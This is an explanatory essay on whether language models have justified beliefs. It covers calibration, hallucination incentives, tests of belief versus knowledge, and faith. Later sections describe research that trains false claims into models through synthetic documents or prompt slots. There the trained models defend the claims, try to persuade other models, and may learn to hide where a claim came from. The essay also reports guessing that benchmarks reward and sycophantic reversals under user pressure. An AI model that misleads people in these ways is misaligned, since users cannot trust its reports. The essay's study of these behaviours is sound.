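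The text-prediction argument applies only to language models, not to a nursing robot that works in some other way. Critics can widen it by saying that every AI system is "just" a set of calculations, but then they have to explain why people aren't "just" a set of firing neurons. Without the Chinese room, the grounding argument excludes only models that have learned from text alone, and perhaps not all of those if Mollo and Millière are right about training. The argument from truth excludes base models but not models whose training rewards truth.

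The argument about characters is weakest against a system with one stable persona and a continuous memory. Developers are already trying to make assistants keep to one character. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if they succeeded completely, counting believers by persona would give one believer per model, so even the network would again be a reasonable candidate for the believer.

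## Well-educated belief and what would justify an AI's beliefs

Sydney has a fever and a sore throat. Her doctor examines her, tests a swab and diagnoses strep throat, a bacterial infection. Sydney knows almost nothing about bacteria, but she believes the doctor. At home she gives a language model the doctor's findings without the diagnosis, and it also answers "strep throat". Suppose all three are right. The doctor still has better reasons than Sydney, but the model's position is less clear. Even if the model believes nothing, we can ask whether the belief-like state behind its answer is justified as well as true.

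### What makes a belief well-educated

"Well-educated belief" is an everyday phrase, and people who use it seem to expect four things of the believer. The believer should have good evidence, as the doctor does once she has looked at Sydney's tonsils and tested the swab. The believer should also reason competently from that evidence, which the doctor would fail to do if she forgot that some uninfected people test positive. Confidence should fit the evidence, so the doctor should be surer after the test than before it. Finally, the believer should be open to correction, so the doctor should consider other illnesses if Sydney doesn't get better on antibiotics.

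A well-educated belief can still be false. Some people carry strep bacteria harmlessly and then get a sore throat from a virus, and a careful doctor could easily misdiagnose one of them with strep throat. A hypochondriac who thinks every sore throat is strep will sometimes be right, but his belief isn't well-educated.

### Three theories of justification

Philosophers disagree about which of these things makes a belief justified, or reasonable to hold. Evidentialists, such as Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, say that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the believer has at the time, regardless of how convinced the believer feels. Zheng and colleagues describe a woman on a glass skywalk who has good evidence that it is safe, including inspection results and many safe crossings, but still expects the glass to give way. An evidentialist would say that she ought to believe it is safe.

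The doctor's diagnosis fits what she saw and the result of the swab. Sydney's evidence is that a doctor told her the diagnosis and that doctors are usually right about sore throats. The model has the findings in its context, but these support the diagnosis only when combined with medical knowledge, and the model no longer has the texts it learned medicine from. People have the same problem. The doctor knows that a cough makes strep less likely, but she has probably forgotten who taught her that. Some evidentialists reply that seeming to remember a fact is itself evidence for it. It is unclear whether a model has anything similar, though the internal markings of truth that probes detect might count as similar evidence.

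Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, say a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know the process is reliable. The doctor's methods are reliable, and so is Sydney's habit of trusting qualified doctors about common illnesses. The model's belief is justified too if the model usually gets such cases right.

It is hard to say which process to assess. The model might be very reliable at diagnosing sore throats from a doctor's notes, less reliable at answering medical questions in general, and worse still when patients describe their own symptoms. Its answer to Sydney belongs to all these categories. Conee and Feldman raised this objection to reliabilism as a theory of human belief, and it matters more for language models because small changes in wording can affect how well they do. In practice, the most useful figure is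 the model's success rate on the narrowest group of cases with enough results to measure it.

According to the responsibility view, which Lorraine Code and Laurence BonJour developed in different ways, a justified believer formed her belief as a conscientious person would. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford even thought forming beliefs this way was a moral duty. The doctor was conscientious because she tested a swab instead of guessing. Sydney was conscientious in going to a doctor, but she wouldn't have been if she had ignored a news report that this doctor had lost her licence.

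A model that answers in one step hasn't inquired carefully, because it didn't choose its training text or look for anything that might prove it wrong. An agent that notices a missing swab result, asks for it and checks the current guidelines behaves more like a conscientious doctor. We can judge whether an agent made the checks a careful inquirer would make, even if nobody can blame a model for carelessness and the responsibility lies with its developers.

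### Whether training on human text is testimony

Sydney's belief rests on testimony, philosophers' term for learning something because somebody says so. People learn most of what they know this way, including their own dates of birth. David Hume thought a hearer needs her own reasons to trust a speaker, such as the speaker's record of being right. Thomas Reid thought people may trust what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Sydney's belief is reasonable on both accounts.

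A language model also gets its information from people. If training counted as testimony, the model could be justified in believing that a cough makes strep less likely for much the same reason as a medical student who read it in a textbook. But the student takes the sentence as something an author is telling her, whereas the first stage of a model's training treats a textbook, a novel and an advertisement for a miracle cure the same way. The model may learn that these kinds of text differ, because this helps it predict text, but the procedure doesn't require it to trust one more than another.

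The comparison with a student may also be too demanding. Children pick up many facts from the talk around them, and adults rarely remember who first told them that Paris is in France. A belief can be reasonable even when its source has been forgotten. But children can usually tell at the time whether someone is telling them a story or warning them about the stove, and they learn whom not to believe. So training resembles testimony in that the information comes from other people, but it's unclear whether an AI treats that information the way a child does.

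Errors in the training text matter on any theory of justification. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large collections of text often contain many factual errors, which base models may repeat. Later training removes some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A reliabilist could therefore count what a model absorbed from text as justified only on subjects where people mostly write the truth.

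Text in a model's context is much closer to testimony. If Sydney pastes in a page of guidelines from a health authority, the model receives the claims along with their source and can compare them with those from another source. The same model could therefore hold some beliefs because of something like testimony and others merely because its training produced them.

Sydney also has to decide how to treat the model's answer. Hofweber and colleagues point out that someone can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing about animals. Sydney could likewise treat the answer as evidence from something that might not know or believe anything. She would then need reasons to think it a good indicator of strep throat, because Reid's default trust applies to speakers.

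### Calibration and updating

A believer's confidence fits the evidence only if it is neither too high nor too low. This is hard to judge from one belief, since a doctor who was 80% sure of a wrong diagnosis may have been exactly as confident as she should have been. Over many beliefs, we can check whether a believer is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims she holds with 80% confidence are true, and likewise for every other level of confidence. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

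Suppose that a model makes 200 diagnoses, states its confidence in each, and gets these results:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The model is calibrated when it is unsure and overconfident when it is nearly certain. Researchers often summarise such a table by averaging the gaps, giving each row a weight equal to its share of the cases:

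expected calibration error = (50/200 × 0) + (50/200 × 10) + (100/200 × 15) = 10 points

A perfectly calibrated model isn't necessarily a good doctor. The model was right in 145 of 200 cases, so if it had stated 72.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would no longer have helped anyone decide which diagnoses to double-check. A model could also become calibrated by imitating the way a calibrated person talks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, quote AI researchers who regard this as a kind of dishonesty, because the model would not be reporting any confidence of its own.

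Confidence should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Suppose that 20% of patients with Sydney's symptoms have strep throat, that the swab is positive for 85% of those who have it, and that it is also positive for 5% of those who don't. Before the test, the doctor's credence should be 0.2. If the swab is positive, it should become:

P(strep | positive) = (0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.17 / 0.21 ≈ 0.81

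If the swab is negative, the same calculation gives about 0.04. The probability after a positive swab also depends on how many people with sore throats have strep, so a doctor can't conclude that Sydney is 95% likely to have it just because the test is wrong for only 5% of healthy people.

The evidence on whether language models are calibrated is mixed. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), earlier research found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that models systematically overestimate their chances of being right. The results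 may differ partly because choosing between four options is easier than writing an answer from scratch. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its charts are a poor guide to how well calibrated models are in 2026.

Smolin and Wilder studied newer models and found that the strongest ones' probabilities and choices were mostly consistent. They compared each model's answers with each other, not with the patients' actual conditions, so a model could be perfectly consistent and still far too confident about every patient. Their finding also doesn't establish that models change their probabilities by the right amount. To test that, researchers could give a model the figures for Sydney's swab one at a time, record its probability after each, and see whether it moved from 0.2 to about 0.81. They would also need to try cases where the evidence is a paragraph of a patient's history, because a model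 can pass the numerical test by recognising a textbook exercise.

### Reading a credence off a model

All such tests assume that researchers can find out how confident a model is. Keeling and Street, two researchers at Google, examine three ways of doing this and object to each. They think it is plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They worry that even if models do have credences, the usual methods might not measure them.

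The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask. If a model answers "75%" when asked how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, one might conclude that its credence is 0.75. Keeling and Street object that software picks each token partly at random, so the model might have answered "90%" on another try. Asking a hundred times would test this. If nearly all the answers fall between 93% and 97%, chance is no longer a good explanation. People's reports of their own confidence also vary a little, and we don't dismiss them as worthless.

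Another method is to ask the original question repeatedly and count the answers. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 tries, its credence is supposedly about 0.95. The objection here is that the count depends on settings that the user controls. One of these is the temperature, T, which affects how the software turns the model's score x for each token into a probability:

P(token k) = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

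If "Fincher" and "Tarantino" are the only possible answers and "Fincher" scores one point higher, the model names Fincher 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The weights and the question are the same in each case, so the model's credence presumably is too. Some software also excludes unlikely tokens before choosing, which makes the answers look more consistent.

To solve this problem, Keeling and Street suggest that researchers set the temperature to the value used in training, usually 1, and let the software choose among all the tokens. They add that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief, which is a harder problem. A person who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film will name him every time in a quiz, because he is still her best guess. If a model named Fincher in 60% of its tries, and answers with that frequency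 were right 60% of the time, the frequency would be a useful guide to accuracy, but it might not be the model's credence.

The last method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible replies. Researchers ask whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and look at the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of tokens, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. A model can agree by writing "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so researchers would at least have to add the probabilities of all such replies. They could then divide that sum by the total probability of agreeing and disagreeing, as Hofweber and colleagues do. But this leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. The probabilities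 may also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

One reply to the point about wording is to treat each version of a question as an imperfect measurement of the same thing, much as doctors treat repeated blood pressure readings. Smolin and Wilder's search for one number behind a model's varied answers works roughly like this. Keeling and Street foresaw that researchers might combine answers to differently worded questions, and said that they would still need a reason to think the result revealed a credence. Smolin and Wilder's results supply part of that reason for the strongest models, because the same number helps to predict both what the model says and how it bets, which is much of what people use credences to explain. The results support the method for simple yes-or-no cases, but not yet for everything a model might believe.

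### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. People often call such confident falsehoods hallucinations, although the model isn't seeing anything.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace the problem partly to the first stage of training. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that writes text also gives every possible statement a probability, so one can use it as a judge by counting the statements it finds likely as valid. If the training text doesn't allow anyone to separate true birthdays from false ones, this judge will make many mistakes, and the model must also write many false birthdays. They prove that:

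error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because one date is right and 364 are wrong. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, and training normally keeps it small. So if the model misclassifies 10% of statements in a test where half are true and half are false, nearly 20% of what it writes will be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

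The argument gives a rough prediction for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appear, an idea from Alan Turing. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often. Diagnosing strep throat is different because a model can learn the patterns that connect symptoms and illnesses. A model's good record with sore throats is therefore no reason to trust it about an obscure person's birthday.

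This also explains how a model can be calibrated and still say false things. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it might sensibly spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. The software then picks one, and the user sees "15 June" with no sign that the model gave it a probability of about 0.3%, whereas a person would say she didn't know.

Models could learn to say "I don't know" in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged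 ones, so training on their ratings also discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and not answering scores 0. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect to lose a point by answering, since 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, while a model that is 95% sure can expect to gain half a point. So the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. Some school exams already work like this.

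*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports a more pessimistic result from Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the correct answers on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that someone could easily build a system that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". Both can be right, because a system that is allowed to decline a question doesn't have to know everything. Kalai and colleagues' explanation seems convincing as an account of the incentives, but it puts much of the blame on benchmarks, and developers don't have to train their models to score well on tests that reward guessing.

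### Whether models tell belief from knowledge

A careful believer also needs to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine*, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, tests this with 13,000 questions, which put a thousand statements, half true and half false, into 13 tasks. In one task, a user says he believes something, for example that cracking his knuckles will give him arthritis, and then asks the model whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not cracking knuckles causes arthritis. Other tasks ask what other people, James and Mary, believe, or whether something is true if James knows that Mary knows it.

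On average, models confirmed that the user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the belief belonged to James or Mary, accuracy was 80.7%. The final study, published in 2025, covered 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1. Science Media Centre Spain reports in *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* that the newest of them were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones. So ignorance of the facts doesn't explain why they had trouble recognizing that a user held a false belief.

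Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that models don't properly grasp that a claim must be true for someone to know it, partly because models judged true statements more accurately when the speaker introduced them with "I know". They think this shows the models relying too much on a verbal cue. It could equally be a sign that the models do connect knowledge with truth, since someone who says "I know" is vouching for the claim.

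Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task with ten models that anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They tried 18 expressions in place of "I believe". With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. If the models simply couldn't understand that people have false beliefs, one would expect the gap to vary less between expressions.

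Nguyen and Salim think that the models often answer whether the claim is true instead of the question they were asked. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the answers relied mainly on checking the facts. When the claim was false, these answers were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar expressions, while telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. This is good evidence that the models could already do much of the task. But they still made mistakes about a fifth of the time when told not to check the facts, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, so it isn't clear how common the problem is among the systems that most people use.

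Part of the difficulty may come from the way people talk. If someone says "John thinks the shop is open", a listener may suspect it is closed, because the speaker could have just said that it was open. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 openly available models, finds that verbs like "think" made both people and models more likely to report that someone's belief was mistaken. It is also odd to ask "Do I believe that?" right after saying that one does, and a person might well take the question as a request for an opinion on the claim.

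To study how models relate belief to evidence, Zheng and colleagues described a speaker who believes the opposite of what her evidence supports, and asked models what she could say. The models answered that she could say what she believed, despite her evidence. That is a defensible view of honesty, since the woman on the skywalk would be insincere if she said she thought the glass was safe. But a model that only repeated what it believed, without checking whether the evidence supported it, would fall short of the standard people expect of a doctor.

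### Reliable answers without reasons

Current models meet the four conditions unevenly. They can have good evidence when someone puts reliable documents or test results in their context, and on widely discussed subjects their training gives them something nearly as useful. They often reason well enough to solve hard problems. Their confidence partly reflects their accuracy, but training that rewards guessing makes it less reliable. Their openness to correction is the least certain. Models tend to retract answers that their internal states mark as wrong, which is encouraging, but those markings can be mistaken. And a model that gives up a correct answer because a user insists isn't responding to evidence.

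The model that diagnosed Sydney might also be unable to say why it chose strep throat. BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. BonJour thought it obviously wasn't, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

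Philosophers often contrast such cases with that of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. According to the usual story, experienced sorters are almost always right but can't explain how they do it. Hardly anyone would call their beliefs unreasonable. One difference is that the sorters know they are good at it, because someone has checked their work. So a person may not need to know how she reached a belief if she has some idea of how reliable her method was.

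Asking a model to explain itself doesn't settle which of these cases it resembles. Millière and Buckner report that a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct, and that some models did better after training on reasoning that made no sense. They also describe Paul Boghossian's demanding view of reasoning, on which a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion. A model could write a convincing paragraph about swollen glands that played no part in its diagnosis. People also invent reasons after the fact, so a doctor's explanation is imperfect evidence of how she reached her diagnosis.

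Calibration is a better sign. If a model's confidence is high for the kinds of case it gets right and low for the kinds it gets wrong, it resembles the chick sorters more than Norman, even if it can't describe its method. So a reliable, well-calibrated model could be justified in believing that Sydney has strep throat, even if it couldn't justify that belief to her. A strict defender of the responsibility view would disagree, unless the model had also checked its answer. The belief would still not be well-educated if the model couldn't tell which new findings should lead it to revise the belief.

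Sydney's position is different, because the model's reliability doesn't justify her belief unless she has some reason to think the model is reliable. She could look for results from tests on patients like her, or ask the doctor. If she trusts the answer only because it is worded confidently, her belief isn't justified, even if the model's is.

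## Faith, blind faith and whether an AI can have either

If Sydney believes a model's diagnosis only because it sounds confident, a friend might say she has blind faith in it. People also use "faith" for something they admire. Suppose Sydney's brother, who has gone back to drinking twice, promises he has stopped for good. Nobody can know yet whether he will succeed, but Sydney gives him a key to her flat. She has faith in him, meaning a trust or commitment that goes beyond what the evidence settles. Her faith would be blind if it had nothing to do with how he behaved and finding bottles under his bed couldn't change her mind.

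### Clifford's shipowner and James's mountaineer

*The Ethics of Belief* (Clifford, 1877) tells the story of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. People had suggested to him that she might not be safe, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He told himself instead that she had come home from many voyages and that Providence would surely protect families looking for a better life. By the time she sailed, he sincerely believed she was sound. She sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance money.

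Clifford held the shipowner responsible for the deaths, however sincere he was, because he had reached his belief by "stifling his doubts". The man would have been just as guilty if the ship had crossed safely, Clifford argued, since what mattered was whether he had a right to the belief on the evidence he had. His general rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira's *Clifford, William Kingdon* describes this as a moralised version of evidentialism. An ordinary evidentialist would call the shipowner's belief unreasonable, and Clifford adds that it was morally wrong to hold it.

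Clifford's story is persuasive because the emigrants drown, but that makes it a poor basis for a rule about every belief. A football fan who is sure, on no evidence, that her team will win on Saturday puts nobody in danger. Clifford answered, in a passage The Spectator quoted in January 1877, that even a harmless belief of this kind makes the believer more credulous, and that a credulous society would lose the habit of testing things. That is a claim about psychology, and it may well be false, since many people who are careless in their beliefs about football are still careful about ships.

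The American philosopher William James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), replied that a person may sometimes believe ahead of the evidence, but only if the choice meets four conditions. It must be living, so that both options appeal to her enough that she might act on either. It must be forced, so that she can't avoid choosing. (Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because she can stay at home.) It must be momentous, like a single chance to join a polar expedition. Finally, it must be a choice that the evidence can't decide.

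In another essay, James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape from a dangerous spot only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. Believing he will make it will steady his nerve, and he will probably succeed, but if he waits for evidence until he is exhausted and trembling, he will probably fall and could die. His belief that he can make the jump therefore helps to make itself true.

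James's conditions don't excuse the shipowner, because an inspection would have settled whether the ship was sound, and his confidence couldn't make it sounder. The climber is a special case, because most beliefs have no effect on whether they are true. Believing in God doesn't make God exist, so James used a different argument for religious belief, which was his main interest. Someone who refuses to believe until she has proof protects herself from error but may miss an important truth, and evidence can't settle which would be worse. A follower of Clifford could reply that people can act on a possibility without believing it. The climber has to jump, but perhaps he only needs to concentrate on the far ledge, not believe he will reach it.

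### Relying on someone without being sure

Some philosophers think that faith doesn't require belief. Daniel Howard-Snyder describes it as resilient reliance. On his account, if Sydney wants her brother to stay sober, relies on his staying sober in what she does, and tends to keep relying on it when things get difficult, she has faith that he will. She needn't be confident, and might give him the key even if she thinks his chances are about even. But if she were convinced that he would fail, she could no longer have faith. Defenders of this view often mention Mother Teresa, whose private letters describe decades of doubt about God, but who kept her vows and continued her work.

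On this account, the shipowner is a bad model of faith because he had got rid of his doubts by the time the ship sailed. Sydney keeps hers, so she can go on noticing how her brother is doing.

Lara Buchak defines faith in a claim as being willing to take a risk on it and preferring to do so without first looking for more evidence. For example, a man who has faith that his wife is faithful doesn't hire a detective to check.

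Declining to look at free information seems unreasonable, since it normally can't hurt a person to look and then do what she was going to do anyway. Buchak replies that this argument assumes people should choose by average results, and that someone who reasonably dislikes risk may do better not to look.

Suppose an old friend asks Sydney to open a café with her. The café would be worth 10 to Sydney if the friend is reliable and 0 if she isn't, while Sydney's present job is worth 6. Her credence that the friend is reliable is 0.9. She could ask the friend's last employer for a reference, but employers give bad references to 20% of reliable people and 60% of unreliable ones. By Bayes' theorem, a bad reference should lower Sydney's credence to 0.75.

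If Sydney went by averages, the café would be worth 7.5 to her even after a bad reference. She would open it whatever the employer said, so asking would be harmless but useless. Buchak allows a more cautious person to give a chance *p* of a better result less weight than *p*, for example *p*². The values are then:

open the café without asking = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

open the café after a bad reference = 0.75² × 10 ≈ 5.6

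Since 5.6 is less than 6, a bad reference would make her stay in her job. If she plans to ask first, she has a 96% chance of ending up with at least 6 and a 72% chance of ending up with 10, which is 4 more:

ask first = 0.96² × 6 + 0.72² × 4 ≈ 7.6

Sydney therefore does better to commit without asking for a reference. If she asks, she has a 24% chance of getting a bad one, and in three-quarters of those cases the friend is reliable and she would turn down a good business. The result depends on how good the evidence is. If only 10% of reliable people got bad references and 80% of unreliable people did, asking first would be worth about 8.4, and she should ask.

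So Buchak defends faith only for people who already have good evidence and can't easily get decisive evidence. The shipowner had doubts about the ship and could have had it inspected, so this argument doesn't justify his faith either.

### What makes faith blind

Clifford's rule has a further difficulty, because checking one thing means relying on others. A shipwright who inspects a hull relies on his eyes and on his memory of what sound timber looks like. In *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the things people take for granted to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put for the door to turn. A chemist can't run an experiment while seriously doubting that her apparatus exists. A child has to take some of what adults tell her on trust before she can learn what evidence is.

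It doesn't follow that all belief is equally a matter of faith. Sydney can't collect evidence that the world has existed for more than five minutes, because everything she might consult, including her own memory, would be in doubt too. But she can look under her brother's bed. It makes sense to keep the phrase "blind faith" for claims that evidence could bear on, and to require two things of it:

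1. The belief did not arise from evidence.
2. Good evidence against it would not change it.

A man who thinks bulls hate the colour red because he saw it in a cartoon has a belief that didn't come from evidence. If he drops it after reading about an experiment with bulls, his belief was badly founded but not blind. A scientist who reached a theory from careful measurements and now ignores every later result is dogmatic, but her belief came from evidence. A father who has always been certain that his son is innocent, never looked at the case, and dismisses a video of the crime has blind faith, because his belief didn't come from evidence and evidence doesn't change it.

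### False beliefs that researchers train into models

It is often hard to find out where a person's belief came from, but researchers can put a belief into a language model themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false claims into models and then measured how far the models treated them as knowledge. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

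For each claim, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. In one, bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of the real 350°F. Another language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much as in the first stage of a model's training. They compared this method with stating the claim persuasively in the model's instructions and with editing the weights directly. They tested four kinds of claims.

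| Kind of claim | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Expert knowledge |
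| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers measured generality by checking whether a model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models trained on the documents used their implanted claims in these tasks, as did models that had the claim in their instructions, but models with edited weights mostly did not. The trained models also gave answers consistent with their claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description, instead of on varied documents, repeated the claim about as well but was much less likely to reason from it.

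To measure robustness, the researchers put the models under pressure. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One model was trained on documents saying the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers told it that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed, it still wrote that the amendment had passed. A model that had the same claim only in its instructions gave it up at once. The trained models also stuck to the false claims in four-turn debates against a second model, and often tried to persuade the other model. Giving a reasoning model more time to think, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

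The third measure was representation. Ordinary truth probes marked most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. This is weak evidence, because the probes did the same for claims in the instructions, which the model abandoned when questioned. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes to find any direction that separated the two. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

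Claims that contradicted basic knowledge did much worse on nearly every measure. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as the error. It is hard to say that this model believed in inverse cube gravity, because it showed only part of the behaviour that goes with the belief. Its other knowledge of physics seems to have kept it from acquiring the rest.

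### Whether the implanted beliefs are blind

The Kansas model may have had evidence for its belief. It had read thousands of documents that agreed with each other, and a person who had read only those would have had good reason to believe them. If the documents fully explained the belief, the model would be misinformed, like a child who learned false history from her school books, and we wouldn't call its belief blind faith.

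But how good the evidence looked had little effect on what the models learned to believe. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and this made no clear difference to what the models believed. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Belief depended most on the documents agreeing with each other and stating the claim directly.

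In another test, the researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly, the model easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them did not make it apply that judgment. Training failed for every kind of claim only when the researchers used conversations as training material and told the model throughout to pretend that the claim was true.

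Krasheninnikov and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024, finding that models can learn during training to trust text that looks reliable and to absorb more of its content. The two results may not conflict. In the earlier experiments, the models could learn from the training material which markings went with useful text. Slocum and colleagues changed the names and affiliations in documents that all supported the same story, so their model saw no examples of an untrustworthy-looking source being wrong. Even so, a careful reader would distrust a document labelled as false without first seeing examples of such documents being wrong.

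The models did better when they met evidence in conversation. When the researchers had a web search return a detailed account of what had really happened, the models' belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. The debates may give the wrong impression because the second model mainly offered arguments. In the Kansas debate, it began by objecting that such a narrow victory could hardly have changed the law immediately. That is a poor objection, and someone who really had read about a 52% to 48% result would be right to resist it.

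So most of these beliefs don't meet the second condition for blind faith. However, an untouched model that knew the truth also often switched to the false version after a search returned a detailed account of it. The model that gave up a false belief may therefore have simply adopted whatever was on the latest authoritative page, rather than judged the evidence well. Clifford's word "credulous" describes this better than "blind faith".

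### False claims in the prompt

Forty thousand documents are at least something like evidence, but in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the same effect from a single sentence. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims. Before each document, a labelled slot in the prompt stated the claim the document took for granted. They then filled the slot with a claim the model had never seen and checked whether it would treat that as knowledge too.

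One of the claims was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One of the researchers' questions was roughly how far above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't mention the prompt as its source in its answer or written reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000.

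The original model often went along with the claim too, but it almost always said where the claim came from. The trained model wrote as though it had known the claim all along, and sometimes made up authorities to support it. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up in the middle layers while the model was answering. In the trained model, the count for a false claim in the slot was about as low as for a true one. In the original model, the count for a false claim was much higher.

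This is closer to belief without evidence than anything in the experiments with documents, because a bare sentence in the right part of the prompt was enough. But when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model gave up its belief more often than models trained on thousands of documents about one claim did. Blind faith would be held stubbornly on little or no evidence, but here the belief with the least evidence was the less stubborn one.

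The 86% should be read with caution, because the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the slot, which raised its score further. They warn that this may have taught the model to hide its source without making it believe the claim more strongly. For claims about the model's own situation, they measured only what it did, so they don't say that it believed them.

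### Giving in to a user

Outside the laboratory, people more often meet the opposite problem, a model that drops a correct answer because someone objects. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls sycophancy "regressive" when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, and "progressive" when it changes a wrong answer to a right one.

The rates vary a good deal between studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports an early experiment in which ten models, asked only "are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. In 2025, Fanous and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medicine with a benchmark called SycEval. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, moving to a right answer in about 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%.

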